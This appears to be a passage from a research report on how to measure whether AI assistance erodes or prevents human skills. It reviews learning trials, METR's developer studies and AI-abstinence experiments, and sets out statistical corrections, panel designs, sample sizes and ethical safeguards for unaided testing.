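*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which covered 7,200 students. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using AI tools designed by their own instructors either immediately or a term later. The tools included coaches that asked questions and role-plays with simulated clients. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations relative to the classes still waiting (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). Hamsa Bastani, who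 led the Turkish trial, also co-wrote this paper.

| Trial | Practice | Unaided result with AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | School mathematics, plain chatbot | 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues | School mathematics, hints only | No detected difference |
| Liu and colleagues | Fractions, first experiment | 57% solved, compared with 74% |
| Liu and colleagues | Fractions, second experiment | 71%, compared with 77% |
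| Liu and colleagues | Reading | 76%, compared with 89% |
| Shen and Tamkin | New programming library | Substantially lower |
| Wu and colleagues | Logic puzzles | Same accuracy, slower with cheap AI |
| Contractor and Reyes | Unfamiliar topic | 0.28 standard deviations higher, 0.21 a week later |
| He and colleagues | Lung scans | 10 points higher |
| Li and colleagues | University courses | 0.32 standard deviations higher (compared with classes still waiting) |

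Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Many of these experiments tested specially designed tutors, so the average does not describe ordinary AI use.

### Why the trials disagree

People who ask AI for answers learn less than people who ask it for explanations. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of the participants with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. Those participants solved 65% of the final questions, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and 77% for the no-AI group. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so less motivated people may have been more likely to ask for answers, although the groups had scored about equally on an easy test beforehand.

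Trials that randomly vary how people use AI avoid this problem. Contractor and Reyes found six in which researchers gave everyone the same AI tool but steered some people towards learning from it instead of having it do the work. In four of the six, those people did better on later tests, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In a similar experiment by Maier and colleagues, 704 people practised fractions, and some received messages about how much help they had been asking for and what this meant for their skills. Those who received the messages asked for complete answers less often, and their odds of solving a problem in the unaided test were about 50% higher. Rewarding people with points for using less help had no detectable effect.

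The amount of help an AI gives per request may also matter. In an earlier puzzle trial, reported in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave one group an AI that revealed three positions at a time and another group an AI that revealed one. The first group did as well afterwards as people without AI, and the second did slightly worse, though the evidence for a difference was again weak.

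Time is another reason for the different results. Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same 35 minutes, and students with AI spent less of it writing and more reading and searching. Outside a laboratory, people can use AI to finish sooner and then stop. Contractor and Reyes cite research on Chinese secondary pupils in which the exam-score loss associated with AI was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. A trial with a fixed study period cannot detect harm from studying for less time.

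The AI systems also left people with different amounts of work to do. Liu and colleagues' chatbot gave a complete solution to anyone who typed "answer?". The system in the lung-cancer trial gave a probability of cancer and, for some novices, the features behind it, but participants still had to look at the scan and decide. Its assessments were mostly correct, so they also served as worked examples.

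These results don't contradict each other, because each concerns a particular use of a particular system. Nearly all of them also concern people who were still learning, so they are mainly evidence about skill non-formation. They provide little evidence on whether a radiologist with 20 years' experience loses skill after three years with an assistant. The practice periods are also short. In the seven-week study *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change* (2025), participants used ChatGPT in eight sessions of 30 to 60 minutes. That is at most eight hours, which is less time than many office workers spend using AI in a fortnight.

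### When the no-AI group has used AI for years

When Contractor and Reyes ran their trial in spring 2025, more than 80% of students at the college already used AI. The group that had to work without it had therefore already been exposed to it, and the trial measured only the effect of a little more AI use.

Taking AI away can also affect the no-AI group directly. Students who normally ask a chatbot to explain difficult articles have to work through them on their own, which they may no longer be used to doing.

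Suppose students who had never used AI would score 60% after 35 minutes of study. Regular users score 56% when they have to study without AI and 63% when they study with it. The trial correctly finds that AI adds 7 points for regular users. But regular users with AI score only 3 points higher than students who never had it, and regular users without AI score 4 points lower. A reader who treated the no-AI group as if they had never used AI would overestimate the benefit and miss the 4-point loss.

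Suddenly taking AI away can disrupt people's work. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a diary study of ten frequent users of language models in South Korea who were asked to do without them for four working days. Some postponed tasks until the study was over, and others accepted lower-quality work from themselves. Several found it hard to choose search terms, which had once seemed simple. The study had no comparison group and did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show that anyone had lost a skill. But it suggests that a test given in the first days without AI measures frustration and lower standards as well as ability.

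### The METR experiment

When METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to repeat a successful trial, it found that some people will not work without AI even for pay (METR, 2026). In the first trial, in the first half of 2025, METR studied experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. The programmers listed the tasks they planned to do, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one, and the programmers recorded how long each task took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

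In August 2025, METR began a second round with newer AI tools. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first round. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both confidence intervals include no effect. METR concluded that the data did not reliably show how much AI speeds up programmers.

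The main problem was that more developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR's pay cut from $150 an hour to $50 probably contributed, but its interviews and surveys suggested that developers declined mainly because they now expected more from AI. One participant compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

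Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks that METR assigned to the no-AI condition, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while their AI agents were running, which made their recorded times hard to interpret.

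METR believes that its estimates probably understate how much AI speeds up developers, because the people and tasks AI would have helped most were missing. Random assignment could not correct this, since it balances only the people and tasks that enter the trial. Unfinished tasks, by contrast, drop out after assignment, so the tasks that remain in the two conditions may no longer be comparable.

METR measured speed, but a trial of unaided accuracy would have the same problems. Suppose that a hospital invites 100 radiologists to spend a month without their AI assistant. Twenty refuse, and they happen to be the ones who have come to depend on it most. Their unaided accuracy has fallen by 8 points, and everyone else's has fallen by 2. The average decline is

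0.20 × 8 + 0.80 × 2 = 3.2 points,

but even a perfect study of the 80 who agree would find only 2. The bias could also go the other way, if the people who refuse are busy experts who have lost nothing. If participants choose their own cases, they may also hold back the difficult ones that they can no longer read alone.

Researchers can prevent the second problem by giving everyone the same test. METR is considering fixed tasks for its future experiments, as well as shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. Refusal is harder to prevent, but researchers can find out how much it matters. They could offer people who decline the month without AI a well-paid hour of unaided testing instead. If those people score about the same as the volunteers did at the start, their absence is less worrying.

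METR's method of assigning tasks instead of people would not suit a study of decline. It measures how much AI helps with the task at hand, but a developer who works with AI on Monday and without it on Tuesday brings any loss of skill to both days, so the loss would largely cancel out in the comparison. To measure lasting effects, researchers have to assign each person to one condition throughout the study. METR notes that this would make developers even more reluctant to join and would make effects harder to detect.

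### Two weeks without AI

If most available participants already use AI, researchers can randomly assign some of them to stop. Zhao, Wang and colleagues did this with 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States between May and July 2026 (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026). One group gave up AI assistants for 14 days and the other for one day. The design follows earlier experiments in which Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate their Facebook accounts. Because both groups give up AI for some time, people in the comparison group have less reason to drop out and find it harder to guess what result the researchers expect.

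The trial measured loneliness and social life rather than accuracy. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. No abstention trial of this length seems to have tested people's judgment yet, but this one is still a useful guide to whether such a study is feasible.

Of the 7,900 ChatGPT users the researchers screened, 2,895 were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The researchers enforced the ban with a browser extension that blocked 36 AI services, and they checked each participant's ChatGPT history for messages sent from any device. Someone who used a different chatbot on a phone could still have gone undetected unless they admitted it.

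Of the 306 people assigned to two weeks without AI, 263 completed the final survey, and 214 of those had kept to the rule throughout. So 70% of the group are known to have complied. That is encouraging, but these people had volunteered for payment and stood to lose an $80 bonus if they used AI.

Zhao and colleagues point out that as non-users become scarcer, it will be harder to study AI by giving it to new people, and trials that take it away will become more important. Researchers could adapt their design by adding an unaided test at the start and another at the end. They should also ask the comparison group to stop using AI two or three days before the final test. Otherwise that group would take the test on its first morning without AI, while the other group would have had two weeks to adjust, and a brief effect of stopping could be mistaken for a lasting loss of judgment.

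### How long abstinence has to last

A trial of this kind measures only what people regain without AI, which may be less than they lost. In the earlier invented example, AI use had lowered office workers' accuracy from 73% to 69%. Suppose their accuracy rises to 70% after two weeks without AI and 72% after a year, and then stops improving. A two-week trial would measure an effect of 1 point and a one-year trial an effect of 3 points, although the workers had lost 4.

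Nobody knows what the real curve looks like, so researchers cannot say in advance how long a trial needs to last. They can test people several times, for example after two, four and eight weeks, with different but equally difficult questions. If the gap between the groups is still growing at the last test, the trial was too short. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, the gap between the groups in the number of people they talked to each day was still widening during the second week. If social habits take more than two weeks to settle, a skill that depends on practice may take much longer.

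If the gap stops growing, the researchers have probably measured the part of the loss that people can regain by themselves. But they can't tell whether the people who gave up AI have reached their unexposed baseline or stopped short of it, as the office workers did at 72%. A trial that finds no improvement is equally ambiguous, because AI use may have caused either no loss or a permanent one. People who give up AI also remain indirectly exposed to it.

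A period of work without AI is least informative about skills that people never developed. A young lawyer who has always had AI summarise court decisions has no earlier skill to return to. Two months without AI might provide some practice, but not the years of reading and correction that an older colleague had. Researchers could instead train such people without AI. That would show whether they can still learn the skill, but not how good they would have been if they had learned it at the usual time.

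Longer trials are expensive and lose more participants. At $40 a week, eight weeks of abstinence would cost $320 per person, or $96,000 for a group of 300, and the offer might attract only people who don't depend on AI much. Zhao and colleagues found larger reductions in loneliness among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but found no link with hours of daily use. A judgment trial should record account age and daily use, since a larger recovery among long-term users would suggest that the loss builds up over time.

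### Correcting for people who use AI anyway

Some people in a no-AI group will use AI during the practice period, which makes the two groups more alike and the measured effect smaller. If researchers know how many did so, they can correct for it.

Suppose that a no-AI group scores 3 points higher than an AI group in the final unaided test, but 30% of the no-AI group used AI during practice. Everyone in the AI group used it too. The simplest assumption is that the 30% would have used AI whichever group they were in, so their assignment made no difference to their scores. The 3 points must then come entirely from the other 70%:

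3 = 0.70 × effect + 0.30 × 0,

which gives an effect of 3 / 0.70 = 4.3 points. In general, researchers divide the difference in scores by the difference in the share of people who used AI. If only 90% of the AI group had used it, they would divide by 0.90 − 0.30 and get 5 points.

Contractor and Reyes had the opposite problem, because only about 70% of the students who were allowed to use AI did so. Almost nobody in the other group used it. The 7.2-point difference between the groups therefore corresponds to a gain of 10.4 points for students who used AI because they were allowed to.

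The calculation assumes that nobody would use AI only if it were forbidden. It also assumes that assignment affects the final score only through AI use, which would be false if people in the no-AI group tried harder because they felt watched. The share of rule-breakers must also be right. If 45% had secretly used AI instead of 30%, the same 3 points would imply an effect of 5.5.

Zhao and colleagues counted anyone who sent even one message during the 14 days as having broken the rule, although someone who sent only one had still mostly given up AI. A correction that treats such people like those who never stopped using AI would be too large.

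The result also applies only to people who follow their assignment. The effect on people who can't or won't stop using AI could be larger or smaller. The correction does not make weak evidence stronger, because it increases the margin of error in the same proportion as the estimated difference. For example, a difference of 3 points with a margin of 2 becomes 4.3 with a margin of 2.9.

Excluding the 30% who broke the rule can create an apparent decline where none exists. Suppose that AI has no effect, that weaker participants are more likely to break the rule, and that the AI and no-AI groups both average 69%. Within the no-AI group, the rule-breakers average 62% and the rest average 72%. Excluding the rule-breakers makes the no-AI group seem 3 points better than the AI group, but only because it has lost weaker participants. Researchers should therefore first compare everyone as assigned,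 and then report the corrected figure next to that result.

### Correcting for people who drop out

People who leave a trial before the final test have no score, so researchers cannot compare the full groups they assigned. This matters most when more people leave one group than the other. Suppose 95% of the AI group finish but only 80% of the no-AI group do, because some get tired of working without AI. On the final test, the no-AI finishers average 71% and the AI finishers average 68%. The 3-point gap could mean that AI lowered accuracy, or that people who would have scored lower left the no-AI group.

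A method known as Lee bounds, after the economist David Lee, shows how much the second explanation could matter. It assumes that everyone who would finish without AI would also finish with it. Of every 100 people in the AI group, 80 would then have finished in either group, and 15 finished only because they had AI. Those 15 have no counterparts among the no-AI finishers, and they make up

(95 − 80) / 95 = 15.8%

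of the AI group's finishers. Nobody can tell which people they are, so researchers try both extremes. They first remove the best 15.8% of scores from the AI group, then put them back and remove the worst 15.8%. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, each removal shifts the average by about 2.9 points.

| Scores removed from the AI group | AI group's average | No-AI group's average | Estimated decline |
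|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 71% | 3.0 points |
| Best 15.8% | 65.1% | 71% | 5.9 points |
| Worst 15.8% | 70.9% | 71% | 0.1 points |

The decline for people who would finish in either group is therefore between 0.1 and 5.9 points, before allowing for sampling error. With 200 people in each group, sampling error would widen that range enough to include no decline.

Excluding people after assignment has the same effect as dropout. For example, in their first experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems or failed an attention check. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, presumably because the chatbot helped weak participants to pass. About 74% of the group without AI and 97% of the AI group remained, so Lee bounds would remove 24% of the scores in the AI group.

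The published average and standard deviation imply that between 20% and 31% of the AI group got all three test questions wrong. Removing the lowest-scoring 24% would leave the remaining AI users with an average of roughly 73% to 75%, about the same as the no-AI group's 74%. The whole 17-point loss in that experiment could therefore be due to differences in who remained in each group. Liu and colleagues recognised this problem, and in their second experiment they excluded people based on a test taken before anyone had AI, and removed similar shares of both groups. That experiment found a loss of 6 points, which is more credible.

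In Zhao and colleagues' trial, 74.3% of people assigned to give up AI for one day completed the final survey, compared with 85.9% of the two-week group, perhaps because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group less than $6. To allow for this difference, Lee bounds would remove the highest or lowest 13.5% of the two-week group's scores. If scores follow a bell curve, that would shift the group's average by about 0.25 standard deviations in either direction, more than twice the trial's main effect of 0.10. Zhao and colleagues used other methods to allow for dropout and got similar results each time, but those methods assume that the information they had about participants accounts for who left.

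Lee bounds might not be valid there either. The bonus may have kept some people in the two-week group, while two weeks without AI may have made others quit who would have put up with one day. If both happened, some people would have finished only in the two-week group and others only in the one-day group, which violates the method's main assumption. Paying both groups the same amount for taking the final test, whether or not they had kept to the rule, would remove one cause of unequal dropout and give people less reason to hide their AI use.

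## Starting a baseline now for later comparison

Only a few archives record how well today's AI users made judgments before they started using AI, and a trial that begins in 2026 cannot fully make up for the missing data. But researchers can test people now and use the results as a baseline when they repeat the test in later years.

A baseline measured now will not show earlier losses. In the invented example of the office workers, past AI use had already lowered their accuracy from 73% to 69%. A team that first tests them this year will record 69%. If they score 66% in 2031, the team will know about the 3-point drop since its first test, but not about the 4-point drop before it. The team will also have to work out how much of the 3-point drop AI caused, since a heavier workload or a change of staff could lower scores too.

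Unlike PISA, the new baseline records each person's accuracy before their AI use changed. Suppose people who greatly increase their use after 2026 score 4 points lower in 2031 than people whose use stays level. If the two groups scored the same in 2026, the gap cannot be due to a difference in ability that already existed then.

### Setting up the panel

The team should recruit its panel, the group it tests repeatedly, from a list such as a hospital's staff register or a year's intake of trainees, rather than by advertising. It will need to recruit comparable people in later years, and a list makes that much easier.

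People remember their AI use poorly, so the team should ask permission to measure the amount and kind of use from their chat histories. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of conversations between 770 people and language models over four waves, uses random identifiers to connect each person's sessions. But the text of a conversation can still reveal who wrote it, so it is safer to keep only counts and categories, such as 40 messages about homework in March. A chat history from one product doesn't show use of any other, so the team still needs a questionnaire.

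The team then writes or collects enough items for several years and keeps most of them secret. With 300 archived X-rays, for example, it could use 60 a year for five years. To avoid mistaking a harder set for worse judgment that year, it can give half of the panel set A in 2026 and set B in 2027, and give the other half the same sets in reverse order. The panel should take the test in person once a year, under the safeguards against covert AI use described earlier.

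### How many people a small change requires

A change of 0.1 standard deviations is a reasonable target. On a test where individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, that is 1 point. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the change is real. If they test a new sample in each wave, the number of people they need per wave is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² / *d*²,

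where *d* is the change in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.842 from the 80% power. With *d* = 0.1, this gives about 1,570 people. Because *d* is squared, halving the change quadruples the sample.

The team needs fewer people if it retests the same ones, because comparing each person with their earlier self cancels out most of the differences between people. If scores on the two tests correlate at *r*, the team needs 1 − *r* times as many people. With *r* = 0.7, that is 0.3 × 1,570, or about 470 people.

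Those 470 people must still be in the panel at the end. If 15% of the panel leave each year, 44% remain after five years, so the team has to start with about 1,060. The correlation will probably also fall over time. If it falls to 0.5, the team needs 785 people at the end and about 1,770 at the start.

Recruiting extra people does not correct the bias that arises when some kinds of people are more likely to leave. *Cognitive Ageing in Great Britain in the New Century* points out that people do not leave long-running studies of ageing at random, and the same is probably true of a panel on AI. The team can check whether people who left had lower scores in 2026 than those who stayed, but not whether their scores fell faster afterwards.

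### Separating practice from change

People do better on a test they have taken before, and the gain can be larger than the decline the team is looking for. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a review, reports an average gain of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations when people retake an identical test and 0.22 to 0.23 when they take a different version. If the new version differs only superficially, the gain is often almost as large as with an identical test. Keeping a secret bank of items therefore reduces the gain but does not eliminate it.

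Waiting longer between tests doesn't eliminate practice effects either. Elman, Buchholz and colleagues (2025), in *Practice effects persist over two decades of cognitive testing*, used data on 1,608 American men who had served in the military during the Vietnam era. The men took 30 cognitive measures up to four times, about six years apart. In the second and third waves, the study added men of the same age who had never taken the tests. After adjustment for age and for an ability test all the men had taken at about 20, any advantage the returning men had over these newcomers came from practice.

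At the first retest, 12 of the 30 measures showed a statistically significant practice effect, of 0.14 to 0.34 standard deviations, and 7 still did at the third. The effects were largest on tests of memory and spatial ability. Practice also hid some of the men's decline. In the last wave, 16.3% met the criteria for mild cognitive impairment on their raw scores, compared with 21% after correcting for practice. Practice could also hide a decline in a panel study of judgment. If practice raises scores by 0.2 standard deviations and AI use lowers them by 0.1, the panel will appear to have improved.

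Newcomers solve this problem at a high price in participants. Suppose the panel averages 69% in 2026 and 70% in 2027, and newcomers tested in 2027 average 68%. Practice is worth 70 − 68 = 2 points, and the panel's real change is

(70 − 69) − (70 − 68) = 68 − 69 = −1 point.

The panel's second score has dropped out of the calculation, leaving a comparison between two different groups of people, so the team again needs about 1,570 people in each. Retesting the same people lets the team use fewer people only if it already knows how much practice adds to scores.

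The team can recover some of it in two ways. If it has an old exam result for everyone, as Elman and colleagues had the ability test, it can adjust for differences between the groups. An old result that correlates at 0.7 with the new test cuts the number of people needed to about 800 per group. The team can also compare changes within the panel, between people whose AI use rose and people whose use did not. If practice helps both groups equally, its effect cancels out.

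| Comparison, for a change of 0.1 standard deviations | People needed |
|---|---|
| New sample in each wave | 1,570 per wave |
| Same people retested, practice gain known | 470 |
| Same, if 15% leave each year for five years | 1,060 at the start |
| Panel's first score against newcomers' score | 1,570 in each group |
| Same, adjusted for an old exam result | 800 in each group |
| Change among people whose AI use rose against change among others | 940 in each group |

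(All rows except the first, fourth and fifth assume a correlation of 0.7 between a person's two scores. The fifth assumes the same correlation with the old exam.)

A panel alone could show whether people who use more AI fall behind people who use less, but researchers need new participants to tell whether everyone is getting worse.

### Fan's proposal to link AI logs to unaided tests

Fan sets out the most detailed plan of this kind, starting from what she calls the stock–formation gap. Usage data from AI companies cover millions of conversations, mostly by skilled people applying abilities they already have. The data don't show whether learners are acquiring abilities of their own. Trials measure that, but with about a thousand participants at most.

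Fan proposes to recruit students who use a general-purpose chatbot for ordinary coursework. With their consent, every turn of their conversations would be labelled by topic and by whether the student or the chatbot did the planning, writing, monitoring, checking and correcting. The students would take a test before the course, then unaided tests on the same topics, some straight away, some after a delay, and some with unfamiliar problems. Researchers could then see whether students who had left the writing and checking to the chatbot remembered less. A separate experiment would randomly vary whether the chatbot gives answers, hints or feedback.

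Two pilots with public data shaped the plan, mainly through their failures. In one, Fan tried to classify 2,644 descriptions of work tasks by the kind of thinking they require, using only the first verb of each. Two people who read 100 of the full descriptions agreed well with each other (0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but only moderately with the verb method (0.49). A shortcut like this could sort students' conversations into the wrong groups and hide a real difference between them. Her plan therefore requires people to check the classifier against full texts before anyone uses its results.

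In the other pilot, she reanalysed the conversations and grades of 181 university students. They scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than on supervised exams where they could not. But the exams differed from the assignments in format, timing and how much was at stake, so she could not attribute the gap to AI. There were also too few students to compare different kinds of user. She concluded that the unaided tests have to be designed for the comparison, with matching topics and a sample size worked out beforehand.

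Existing trials suggest effects of around 0.4 standard deviations, which a study with about 100 people per group could detect. Fan recommends planning for 0.1 to 0.2 instead, because ordinary use is more varied than use in a trial and the classifier will make mistakes. She estimates that this requires thousands of students. The table's figures are of the same order of magnitude, but they do not yet account for similarities between students in the same course. If each course contributes 25 students and 5% of the variation in scores lies between courses, the required sample is 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2 times as large.

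The study would show which ways of using AI go with better or worse learning, though Fan acknowledges that the linked logs alone could not establish the cause. The study would not produce a baseline of students unexposed to AI, because most students already use it.

### Whom to test first

The most urgent groups are those with the least exposure, because a measurement taken before they start cannot be replaced later.

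Professions about to adopt AI offer the best opportunity. If a hospital will install an AI assistant for its radiologists next spring, their scores this winter can still be close to a true unexposed baseline. The hospital should test them more than once before then. According to *Correction for retest effects across repeated measures of cognitive functioning*, practice gains are greatest between the first and second tests and level off after about three or four. Three tests before the installation would therefore use up most of the practice effect and show whether scores were already falling.

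If AI keeps people from developing skills, the effect would appear in new trainees. Testing each year's intake shows whether people arrive less able than their predecessors, and testing them again at the end of training shows how much they learn. To compare them with trainees who learned without AI, the programme also has to record the progress of at least one intake before the AI tool arrives, or of trainees at a similar programme that doesn't use it.

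Children who don't yet use AI regularly are likely to be quite young, because many 15-year-olds already use chatbots for schoolwork. Children's scores rise every year even without AI, so a child's own earlier score is a poor baseline. Researchers should instead compare children of the same age in different years, such as ten-year-olds in 2026 and in 2031. The result would then be a difference between generations, subject to all the competing explanations that affected the PISA trends.

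### Testing people at work without AI

Some employers could collect a baseline as part of normal work. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, suggests that departments that use AI should regularly audit how well their doctors perform without it. He calls this a research question rather than a ready standard, because nobody knows how often to test, how small a change an audit could detect, or how much changes in the mix of patients would distort the results.

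Suppose a group of clinics sets aside some routine colonoscopies for doctors to perform without AI. It would need about 820 in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, as in the Polish records. For a fall half as large, it would need about 3,400 in each period.

Routine cases provide a much weaker baseline for rare conditions. *Look how far we have come* reports 8 to 15 breast cancers per 1,000 women screened in high-income countries. At that rate, a radiologist who reads 500 mammograms a year without AI will see between 4 and 8 cancers, too few to tell a good reader from a poor one.

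British breast screening already uses test sets to assess readers' judgment. All UK screening readers have to take part in PERFORMS, a scheme that releases 60 cases twice a year, with an unusually high share of difficult cancers (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*). The scheme began well before AI assistants were common, so if readers continue to take it unaided, it could become one of the best long-term records of professional judgment.

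Regular testing also trains people. *Radiologist Self-training* describes a similar Australian programme and cites research in which yearly practice with its cases raised radiologists' performance by up to 30%. That is good for patients, but a hospital that gives its staff feedback after each test could prevent the decline it is trying to measure. Its scores would then be weak evidence about hospitals that do not test.

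### What airlines learned from checking manual flying

Airlines have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because autopilots do most of the flying but pilots have to take over when the autopilot fails. *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, says that airlines should regularly evaluate how well pilots fly by hand. US rules already require airlines to train pilots in certain manoeuvres, such as recovering from a stall and taking off with a simulated engine failure. Pilots can practise the dangerous ones safely in a simulator.

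The FAA warns that familiar exercises may not measure a pilot's true skill. It recommends adding unexpected ones, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out without automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control. A hospital that tested its doctors on the same few kinds of tumour every year would have the same problem. The FAA also advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. The same caution applies to requiring that every tenth X-ray be read without AI.

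Regulators disagree about how much manual flying belongs on ordinary flights. In non-binding guidance, the FAA suggests that pilots sometimes fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and potentially an entire flight. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, asks for a more careful assessment of when this is safe in its own non-binding bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025). It also recommends using flight data to check whether manual flying makes flights less precise.

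The precedent also shows that an industry can be slow to start measuring. AIN's *DOT IG Stresses Manual Flying Skills, Pilot Monitoring* (2016) reports that the US Transportation Department's inspector general found the FAA lacked a sufficient process for assessing manual flying skills, when automation was in use for about 90% of flight time. A pass-or-fail check mainly shows whether pilots meet a standard, so an airline that wants to detect a gradual decline has to keep the underlying scores.

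### When leaving out AI could harm someone

Patients may be worse off when a doctor works without a helpful tool, whereas a pilot can practise in a simulator without risk to passengers. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. A clinic that read 1,000 mammograms without AI to measure its staff might find one or two fewer cancers. Doctors use colonoscopy to find adenomas, some of which become cancer, though many never do. The meta-analysis mentioned earlier found that AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, if doctors examined the 820 patients in the audit without AI, about 66 would have no adenoma found when AI would have led the doctor to one.

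*Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, recommends periodic "AI-off" practice because patients also need doctors who can work when the AI fails. But the patients who bear the risk of this practice today are not the ones who benefit later, so a hospital should not assume they would agree to it.

A baseline test can usually avoid affecting real decisions by using archived cases. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses assessed ten past intensive-care cases, with and without AI. No patient's treatment depended on the answers. However, people may concentrate more, or less, when they know a case is only a test.

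For live cases, a doctor can record a judgment before seeing the AI's output and then revise it, so the patient still benefits from both. This takes extra time, and doctors who know the AI will check their work may look less carefully than they would alone. Leaving out AI is easiest to defend where nobody yet knows whether the tool helps. If good trials have shown that it does, a hospital should use archived cases, or at least ask patients before leaving it out.

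### Protecting the people who take the test

If a baseline records how well named employees judge without AI, their managers might use it to decide whom to promote or dismiss. If staff expect that, weak performers will avoid the test and others will rehearse or cheat, so the scores will be misleading as well as harmful. Students have similar reasons to worry about how their teachers would use the scores.

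Fan's plan includes safeguards against this. Students could refuse without any academic penalty, a research team, rather than the people who give grades, would control the data, and nobody could use the classifications for important decisions about an individual. The team would delete data after a set time and check whether its classifier makes more mistakes about students who have disabilities or write in a second language. Fan considers it essential to design such a study with students and teachers, and acknowledges that she has not yet done so.

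Professionals may agree to have their records linked when they know the scheme. In a study Chen, Dong and colleagues presented at the *British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2018*, 582 screening staff consented to have their PERFORMS results compared with their real performance, and the researchers matched the data for 533. Consent means less when an employer asks for it directly, so an outside body should recruit participants and not tell the employer who refused. It should also avoid publishing averages for very small departments, where colleagues could guess individual scores.

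Researchers cannot always justify keeping results completely secret, however. If a test shows that a radiologist misses half of all tumours, they can hardly withhold that while she continues to read scans alone. Before the first test, they should decide what score would oblige them to act and whom they would tell, and they should tell participants this before they consent. Checks that decide whether someone may keep working, like those for pilots, are better run separately, with their own rules and a right of appeal.
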